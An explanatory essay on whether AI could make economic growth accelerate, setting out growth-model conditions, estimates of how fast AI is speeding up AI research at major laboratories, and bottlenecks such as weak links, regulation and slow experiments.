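Several measures of AI grow much faster than transistor counts. One is the computing used to train notable AI models, for which Douglas and Verstyuk report estimates up to 2022. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

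METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

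| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI models can complete | Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Computing used to train notable AI models | 2010–2022 | 6 months |
| Performance per unit of training computing | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Computing used to train the largest AI models | 2015–2022 | 10 months |
| Computing used to train notable AI models | 1952–2010 | 18 months |
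| Transistors on a chip | Since the 1970s | 2 years |
| AI papers and patents | Long-run average | 10 years |
| World output | 2008–2025 | 22 years |

The table leaves out the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, because its scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score reached 174 in November.

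Some of these trends depend on rapidly rising spending. Computing used for training grows fourfold in a year when it doubles every six months. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it provides only a 1.4-fold annual increase, so developers must use nearly three times as much hardware or run it for longer. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Spending can't outgrow the economy at this pace forever.

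### What would make these trends raise GDP growth

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, but this doesn't make AI's output ten times as valuable. A customer who needs an hour-long task done gains little from a model that can also do a week-long one. The trend can raise GDP growth only if the longer tasks AI becomes able to do are ones that people value and would otherwise have to pay more for.

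AI's share of the economy would also have to rise while its prices fell. Ordinary computers mostly took over calculation, storage and communication, which account for a small part of all spending. AI could compete for a much larger part, because labour receives about 60% of all income. If AI learned to do more and more of the work people are paid for, its share could keep rising even if each task became very cheap. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the tasks that people still do limit total output in the meantime.

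In the earlier example, AI output grows by 41% a year and everything else by 1%. AI would then have to make up 10% of the economy for total growth to reach 5%, and about 72% for it to reach 30%.

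## How could AI make economic growth accelerate again?

Labour is the one main input to production that no longer grows when output does. If machines could do the work that people do now, extra output could again increase the supply of labour, because it could be used to build more machines. All the main inputs could then grow with output, and the old feedback loop between inputs and output could restart.

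Adding capital without adding labour brings diminishing returns. Labour earns about 60% of income and capital about 40%, so doubling the capital stock with the same number of workers multiplies output by about 2^0.4, or 1.32. Each machine then produces a third less, which leaves less to reinvest per machine, and growth fades unless technology improves. If people can also double the number of machine workers, output doubles. Any improvement in technology raises output further, so the next doubling takes less time. Davidson looked at a wide range of standard growth models and found that they typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively.

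AI could replace labour in making goods and services, in research, or in both. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) treats production and research separately because the consequences differ. Automating production would very probably speed growth up a great deal. Automating research alone might change long-run growth only slightly, or it might cause a sharper acceleration than automating production could.

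### Automating production

People have been automating production for two centuries, but growth has not accelerated indefinitely. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that helps explain why, which Trammell and Korinek present in a simplified form. Output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Machines can do some tasks, and people must do the rest. When machines take over another task, the people who did it move to the remaining ones. Automation therefore has the same effect on output as making workers more productive.

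Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and that machines are plentiful. Output per person is then proportional to

1 / (share of tasks that people still do)²

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows by about 2% a year, close to the long-run American rate. After 150 years people would still do 22% of the original tasks, and growth would be no faster than at the start. Growth would no longer stay steady if machines could do everything, or if automation ran so far ahead of investment that there were too few machines for all the tasks they could do. In both cases, an extra machine can do the same work as an extra person.

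In a hypothetical economy, machines produce nearly everything, including more machines. Each $100 of machinery produces $30 of output a year, people invest a third of that output in new machinery, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery then grows by 10% − 5%, or 5% a year, and so does output. If better technology also raises what each machine produces by 2% a year, output grows by 7% a year at first, by 17% after 35 years, and by more than 30% after about 60 years. If technology improves by 10% a year instead, growth starts at 15% and passes 30% within ten years.

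Growth in this example is superexponential, but output stays finite at every date because technology improves at a fixed rate. People might save less as they got richer, but under the usual assumptions about saving, they would not cut back fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Natural resources could stop growth from continuing to accelerate, since nobody can manufacture more land. Their owners receive less than 5% of income today. If their share were 5% after machines had replaced labour, then in the long run output would grow 20 times (1/0.05) as fast as total factor productivity. The multiplier is now about 1.5, because capital receives only about a third of income in Trammell and Korinek's figures. Productivity growth of 1% a year, which can now support 1.5% growth in output per person, would then support 20% growth in output. The economy would double about every four years, but its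 growth rate would stay constant.

People might also still be needed to produce some of what consumers buy, even if machines could build other machines without help. In one special case, consumption then grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which capital grows. If that fraction were 0.4 and capital grew by 20% a year, consumption would grow by 8% a year, and workers would keep their share of the income from consumer goods. In most of Trammell and Korinek's other cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise, since a small share of a very large output can be a large amount, but they could also fall.

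None of this requires AI to improve quickly, and faster progress would mainly make it happen sooner. As long as somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. If such a machine cost ten times as much as the workers it replaced, and its cost never fell, wage growth of 2% a year would make it competitive after 116 years.

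### Automating research

Now suppose machines can do research but people still have to make the goods. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more machine researchers. But better technology also makes the next idea harder to find, and the exponent β in the idea production function measures this effect. Trammell and Korinek add a second exponent, λ (lambda), which measures how much faster research progresses when research effort increases. λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

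A 1% improvement in technology raises output, and so research effort, by about 1%. This speeds up progress by λ%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas slows it down by β%. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy as a whole implies that λ/β is about one third. Automating research would then not even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. With a population growing by 1% a year, it would raise long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

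There could still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling every ten months, and five more years at this pace would bring six doublings and 640 million virtual researchers. Together with the human ones, they would supply 65 times as much research effort as people do now. With λ/β at one third, this would eventually raise technology by a factor of 65^(1/3), or about four, equal to 70 years of progress at 2% a year. The burst would fade once the number of chips stopped growing faster than the economy, as it eventually must.

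The ratio of one third comes from human researchers, and it might be higher for machines. Human brains exchange information slowly, whereas an AI developer can build one larger system instead of many separate small ones. A laboratory could also run any number of copies of its best model. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded, and that without this fall the ratio would be about three fifths, which is still below 1. However, the ratio is about 5 for computer chips, whose efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working on them, and it appears to be above 1 for AI software.

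Other theories of growth suggest that automated research would achieve less. If scientists must run experiments one after another, beyond some point extra researchers add almost nothing. New ideas may also require information that comes only from using products, and that information accumulates no faster than the economy grows. Competition could also limit the gains, because an inventor profits only until somebody invents something better. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which each innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Rivals then replace each innovation sooner, which makes the other stage less profitable, and growth falls.

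Automating production and research together removes most of this ambiguity, because better technology then also increases the amount of capital that does research. In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth becomes hyperbolic if

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and ξ (xi) is the equivalent percentage for research progress. If the two are equal and β is 3.1, the published estimate for the whole economy, both would have to exceed 0.76, about twice capital's present share of income, for growth to accelerate. As production approaches full automation, α approaches 1 and the left side grows without limit, so growth accelerates no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

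### A condition with four feedback loops

A single β for the whole economy hides the fields where research pays off best. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate AI software and computer hardware from the rest of research, because progress in either makes AI itself more abundant. They find that growth becomes superexponential if

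fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

They call such growth "explosive". The condition is that growth accelerates, so an economy can meet it while growing far more slowly than 30% a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | Between 0 and 1 |
| fS | Share of tasks in software research that AI does | Between 0 and 1 |
| fH | Share of tasks in hardware research that AI does | Between 0 and 1 |
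| fA | Share of tasks in all other research that AI does | Between 0 and 1 |
| βS | How quickly software research gets harder | About 1 |
| βH | How quickly hardware research gets harder | 0.2 |
| βA | How quickly other research gets harder | 3.1 |
| 1−α | Labour's share of income | 0.6 |

Each term traces one way in which AI labour leads to more AI labour. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are, and how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose that it rises by 1%:

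- **Software:** research effort rises by fS%, and software eventually improves by fS/βS%.
- **Hardware:** chips improve by fH/βH% in the same way.
- **Other research:** technology improves by fA/βA%. Output rises by more than this, because people invest part of the gain in extra capital, which raises output again. The total effect is 1/(1−α), or 1.67, times as large.
- **Production:** AI labour raises output directly by (1−α)fY%. The same process of reinvestment turns this into fY%.

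Higher output buys proportionally more chips, so all four effects increase the amount of AI labour. If they add up to more than 1%, each increase leads to a larger one, and if they add up to less, the increases fade out.

The table applies the condition to different combinations of sectors. In each row, AI does the same share f of the tasks in each listed sector and none in the others.

| Where AI does tasks | Left side of the condition | Share of tasks needed |
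|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | f × (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research | f × 5 | 20% |
| Production and other research | f × (1 + 0.54) | 65% |
| Software research | f × 1 | 100% is only the borderline |
| Other research | f × 0.54 | Impossible |

The thresholds are low mainly because of hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.54 in the top row because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. Without the software and hardware loops, AI would have to do 65% of tasks to reach the threshold, instead of 13%.

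Machines already do much of the economy's work, but most of them don't count towards the 13% threshold, because a tractor does not become more abundant when software improves. Computers are harder to exclude. Chip designers have relied on them for decades, and Douglas and Verstyuk attributed about 20% of the inputs to AI research to computing. If the share is similar in hardware research, the economy may already be at the 20% threshold for hardware alone, yet total output has not visibly accelerated. The value of βH could be too low, or computers may contribute less than their share of spending suggests. The economy could also be only slightly above the threshold, where growth would accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

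### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case in which AI does all the tasks in software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. They set the model's parameters to match recent trends in AI progress. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The condition shows why such a small amount of automation outside software matters. With fS and βS both equal to 1, the software term is 1. Better software adds just enough AI labour to offset how much harder it becomes to improve, so software would improve at a constant percentage rate. The other three terms add 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or 0.33, which brings the total to 1.33, so economic growth accelerates.

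AI does not yet do all software research, so the six years should not be counted from 2026. The simulation also does not show how soon people outside the AI industry would notice. With 5% of production tasks automated and labour's share at 0.6, a tenfold increase in AI labour directly raises output by a factor of only 10^(0.6 × 0.05), or 1.07. AI could therefore improve very quickly for some time before total output grew much faster. Trammell and Korinek similarly expect acceleration driven by software research to give little warning in economic statistics.

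The condition treats each f as fixed. In practice, AI would take over tasks gradually, and the tasks that people still did could hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### How reliable are the estimates for software and hardware?

The value of βS is the weakest number in the simulation because it puts software exactly on the borderline. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the evidence using a quantity called r. This is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles, so it corresponds to 1/βS. Forethought's preferred estimate of r for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The next table applies this estimate, and others for particular kinds of software, to the case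 that Davidson and colleagues simulated.

| Estimate | r | Left side of the condition | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, low end of range | 0.4 | 0.73 | No |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.13 | Yes |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan | 1.1 | 1.43 | Yes |
| AI software, preferred estimate | 1.2 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.73 | Yes |
| AI software, high end of range | 3.6 | 3.93 | Yes |

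Growth accelerates in this case only if r is above 0.67. Most of the estimates are above 0.67, but the plausible range extends well below it. A separate review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gives a range of 0.5 to 2, which also includes values too low for growth to accelerate.

The measured values may be too high, for two reasons. Chess programmers benefited from general advances in computer science, so counting only the people who worked on chess understates the effort behind their progress. AI researchers have also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments. If their progress depended on this as much as on their own work, replacing them with AI would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Forethought's preferred estimate is adjusted downward for limited computing power, and upward because better software can do new tasks as well as do old ones more efficiently.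 Both adjustments require a lot of judgement. Davidson and Tom Houlden, who produced the estimate, are also two of the 2026 paper's four authors, so it is not an independent check on that paper.

The 13% threshold hardly depends on software, falling only from 14% to 10% as r for software rises from 0.4 to 3.6. It depends far more on hardware, where Forethought also starts from an r of about 5. If thinking and design work make up only 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and AI supplies none of the rest, r falls to about 3. The threshold for automation in every sector then rises from 13% to 18%, and for hardware research alone from 20% to 33%. Returns will probably fall further as chip makers approach the physical limits of present designs. If chips stopped improving altogether, AI would have to do 39% of the tasks in every sector.

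Forethought estimated about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate without help from the other loops. It gave 65% for chip design, 80% for robots building chips, and about 90% for all three working together. These figures assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that nobody deliberately slows it down. Forethought describes the note as rough, so the percentages are best read as informed guesses, and their order is more informative than their exact values. Chip building is the most likely of the three to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, but it is also the only one that needs factories and machines that don't yet exist.

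### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The September post in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, did 3.1 workdays' worth of work for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June they had done less than one. Researchers were writing code faster and each running more experiments, although they also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

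OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives newer success rates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

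The 46% is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give them, so it can't be used as the value of fS, the share of software research tasks that AI has automated. Researchers presumably choose tasks that agents are good at. If those tasks made up a quarter of all research work, completing 46% of them would amount to about 12% of the total. But the success rate also leaves out some useful work, because an agent that fails alone may succeed after one correction.

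In the model, fS describes how strongly research progress responds to extra AI labour. If fS were 0.46, doubling AI labour would raise research effort by a factor of 2^0.46, or 1.38. OpenAI has not published a figure for fS. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity do, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit progress.

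Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids some of these problems. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

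METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

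A doubling in the pace of progress could come from a single improvement in researchers' tools. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and then helps no further, progress continues at twice the old rate but doesn't keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the case where the acceleration compounds because each generation of models speeds up work on the next. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but about one year of faster progress is too little to show that it will compound. Whether it does depends on how quickly software research gets harder, which is measured by βS, the same uncertain parameter that determines the outcome in the simulated case.

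By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

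Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements may reflect different periods or standards of evidence, but they are also compatible. If AI research is getting harder, a laboratory could need ever more help from AI just to keep improving its models at the same rate.

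## What could hold growth down even if AI can do most work?

AI could speed up its own development for years and still add little to total output, because most products need many different kinds of work. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so holds back the rest. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals, called O-rings, had become brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. Michael Kremer based a 1993 theory of economic development on this idea. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links.

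### When one task becomes unlimited

Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. With a units of one task and b units of the other, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

One unit each of a and b gives an output of 1. If AI multiplies a by ten, output becomes 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, a rise of 82%. If a increases without limit, 0.5/a shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2. It can rise past 2 only if b increases.

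Jones and Tonetti derive a general version. If the tasks that now receive a share s of all spending become unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending on tasks that do not improve | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 5 times | 625 times |
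| 5% | 2.1 times | 20 times | 160,000 times |
| 1% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

When σ is 0.5, the limit is one divided by the share that does not improve. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies it to professional work, where a job can become at most four times as fast if a quarter of it takes as long as before.

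The top row is Jones's example of infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by about 2%. A huge improvement in one product therefore need not transform the economy. But the example covers only the tasks that software already does, whereas AI matters for growth mainly because it could do work that people are now paid to do.

In an example from Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and this made up 50% of the inputs to production. The table gives the same result for σ = 0.2. Spread over ten years, the gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate.

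The March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches almost the same figure with a σ of 0.3 and cognitive work at a third of GDP. Both calculations hold the amount of all other work fixed, as if the people AI replaced stopped working. If they took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain in the March example would be 48%. Few accountants could immediately work as well as existing electricians, so the true figure is probably in between.

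Weak links also exist within jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating part of the job makes the rest of their work more valuable.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti have also measured how weak links affected growth in the past. They divide American production into tasks that firms can do with either workers or machines. A firm automates a task when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using workers, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

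Whether this later gain counts as growth from automation depends on the definition. Jones and Tonetti compare it to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if we count only the first year of a company like Apple, but a lot if we count everything it has done since.

Their main equation splits growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

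The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers improve at theirs. The baseline covers improvements by workers and everything else unrelated to machines. For American private business since 1950, the equation gives

−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% = 1.2% a year.

Nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than workers. The gap between their rates of improvement is at least 3 percentage points in every sector studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

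To estimate the baseline, they needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises labour productivity. With a σ of 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year adds 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, to its growth. Their adjusted measure of labour productivity grew by only 2.3% a year. That leaves about −0.1 points for workers getting better at individual tasks and for all other sources of growth. (The official data had already removed the effect of better education.)

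No official statistics record how many tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. In private business, the estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, while people did the rest. In an earlier version of the work, they attributed only about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February.

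These estimates are sensitive to σ, and even more so to the automation rate. The loss from stopping automation in 1950 falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and workers shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and almost all the growth came from something else. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is plausible because work that people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

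### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these results to simulate future growth. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In one simulation, machines start out improving as fast as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines start out improving as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Despite the name, their productivity initially grows by about 10% a year, far below the 35% annual growth in transistors per chip.

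They have revised their figures several times in 2026. The table combines the rates of machine improvement from the March paper with the growth and income figures from Jones's May talk. Most of the dates are inferred from the growth rates and the March text, because the slides do not give them in words.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, machines improve faster than workers by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
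| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Later growth | 2.3% in 2050, 2.6% in 2075, 3.0% in 2100 | 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 |
| Income compared with constant 2% growth | 1.15 times as high in 2075 | 3.2 times as high in 2040 |

In January, Jones and Tonetti wrote that continuing past trends would make output 19% higher in 2060 than it would be with no acceleration. Their March version lowers the gain to 13% but keeps the date. The date looks like a mistake, because growth in that version reaches only 2.5% by 2075, which would raise income by about 7% by 2060 and about 13% by 2075.

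Growth accelerates in both simulations, but the eventual outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and in the March version of the faster simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. When past trends continue, the two outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so we could not use growth figures from the next few decades to work out which one we were heading for.

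Slow growth this century does not mean a low limit in the long run, even when past trends continue. In the March version, the strength of the feedback between output and automation is 0.95, where 1 is the threshold for an explosion. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year.

If the feedback strength were 0.90, long-run growth would be only 9%, and at 1 or above, growth would have no limit. The simulation is therefore much better evidence that acceleration could be slow than it is for any particular long-run growth rate.

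Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes. The faster one starts with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the recent American rate, so actual growth is already well below it. In the slower one, automation speeds up as rising output pays for more research, but each advance in ideas improves machines only as much as past advances did, when the new technologies were tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets. Historical data cannot show whether advances will improve machines more with AI.

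### Why other models give much faster growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from computing power instead of the history of automation. Investment pays for chips and research into better hardware and software. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a wider range of tasks, and do the work of more people in each one. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

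In a model of this kind, automating 30% of tasks can be enough to push growth above 20% a year, even with weak links. An earlier formula helps to show why. When machines are plentiful and σ is 0.5, output per person is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that people do. Reducing that share from 100% to 70% multiplies output per person by 1/0.7², or 2.04. The annual growth rate depends on how long the change takes.

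| Time taken to automate 30% of tasks | Yearly growth, σ = 0.2 | Yearly growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 27% |
| 5 years | 9% | 15% |
| 10 years | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The pace of automation matters much more here than σ does. At the historical rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, automating 30% of tasks would take about 21 years. Growth would exceed 20% only if AI automated that 30% in less than four years.

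The two models also treat investment differently. Jones and Tonetti fix it at 20% of output. *GATE* simulates an ideal planner who chooses how much to invest and, in the basic version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Such a planner would start building chip factories and data centres long before they were needed. Real investors are less certain. *GATE* has an optional setting for this uncertainty, which its documentation suggests would slow automation. But *GATE* could also underestimate growth, because it leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI.

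Fast automation also allows the result of Davidson and colleagues to hold despite bottlenecks, because AI would keep removing the weak links before they could slow growth down. Jones and Tonetti's equations roughly imply that, with a σ of 0.3 and a stable capital share, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. If people still do 19% of tasks, as the estimate for 2023 implies, at that rate they would do 3% after ten years and about 0.5% after twenty.

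That pace may be hard to keep up, because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks more and more slowly. If it took ten years to halve, the next halving might take twenty years and the one after that forty. Automation could then sustain 30% growth only with continued investment in more machines.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects much faster automation. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be needed for several decades to rewire old buildings, run kindergarten classes and care for patients with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. Once machines can do all such work, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between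 human and automated tasks no longer matters. Bayesian Investor therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster of the two simulations.

This forecast depends on robots. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software already learns about as well as people do, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training. The main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but METR measures that mostly on software, so extending the trend to rewiring a house is a guess. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. But general-purpose AI could make the next kind of robot much quicker to develop, so this one slow example doesn't settle how quickly robots will advance.

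### Can people build AI workers fast enough?

Even if AI could do every job, somebody would have to pay for enough of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap AI workers would need to be. They assume that technology has stopped improving, so that all growth comes from adding AI workers and other capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

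cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, using the price of AI chips and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 calculations per second. At that cost, people need to invest about 20% of output, a normal rate for a rich country. They found that delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce growth only slightly.

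The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $50,000, people would have to invest 46% of output, and at $150,000, all of it. The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot's body, so the calculation fits office work much better than building or nursing. It also assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. But chips keep getting cheaper, and any progress in technology would reduce the investment needed. A shortage of capital therefore looks like a temporary obstacle for cognitive work, but the calculation provides little evidence about physical work.

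### Regulation

Governments could slow growth by restricting the development or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously, but they doubt that restrictions would last. Countries and companies would have strong incentives to use AI, and better chips and algorithms would keep making it cheaper to train. Preventing explosive growth would probably require lasting global cooperation and control over many developers.

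To keep world growth low, nearly every large economy would have to limit automation. Suppose a country that produces a fifth of world output allows full automation and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World output grows by about 12% in the first year. After five years, the country produces 62% of world output, and world output is growing by 32% a year.

The argument is weaker for rules that were not written to limit AI, such as medical licensing, building permits and safety tests. Most countries already have such rules, and each can keep its own without an international agreement. If they protect tasks that account for a fifth of spending from automation, and σ is 0.5, output can rise at most fivefold until the rules change. But a fivefold rise takes only six years at 30% growth, so the rules could limit how long explosive growth lasted without preventing it from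 starting. Governments would also be under great pressure to change rules that held back so much income.

### People who want to be served by people

Some services may need a person even if a machine could do them equally well. People may prefer a human nurse or teacher, for example. Erdil and Besiroglu think many versions of this objection underestimate AI that can do everything a worker does. That is a good answer when people dislike automated services because the services are bad, but it is less convincing for professional sport, which people watch partly because the players are human.

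How much this would limit growth depends on how large these services are and how many people can move into them. Suppose they receive 20% of spending and employ 20% of workers, and σ is again 0.5. If no one moved into them, output could rise only fivefold, even if everything else became unlimited. But if everyone who lost another job moved into these services and did the work as well as the current workers, there would be five times as many services and output could rise 25-fold. At 30% annual growth, that would take about 12 years.

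Growth would slow well before the limit, because human services would take up a rising share of spending as everything else got cheaper. The same mechanism kept computing from transforming total growth. A strong preference for human services would therefore make a permanent explosion unlikely, but would still allow a decade or so of very fast growth.

### Slow experiments

Research also has bottlenecks. A scientist may need months to grow cells, years to follow patients in a trial, or a new machine to test an idea in physics. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that such bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automated much of research and development.

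Suppose that thinking and physical experiments each account for half the cost of research, with a σ of 0.5. Unlimited thinking would then only double research effort. Ideas also get harder to find, and if they do so at the rate estimated for the whole American economy, doubling research effort would eventually raise technology by about 26%, as much as about 12 years of ordinary progress at 2% a year.

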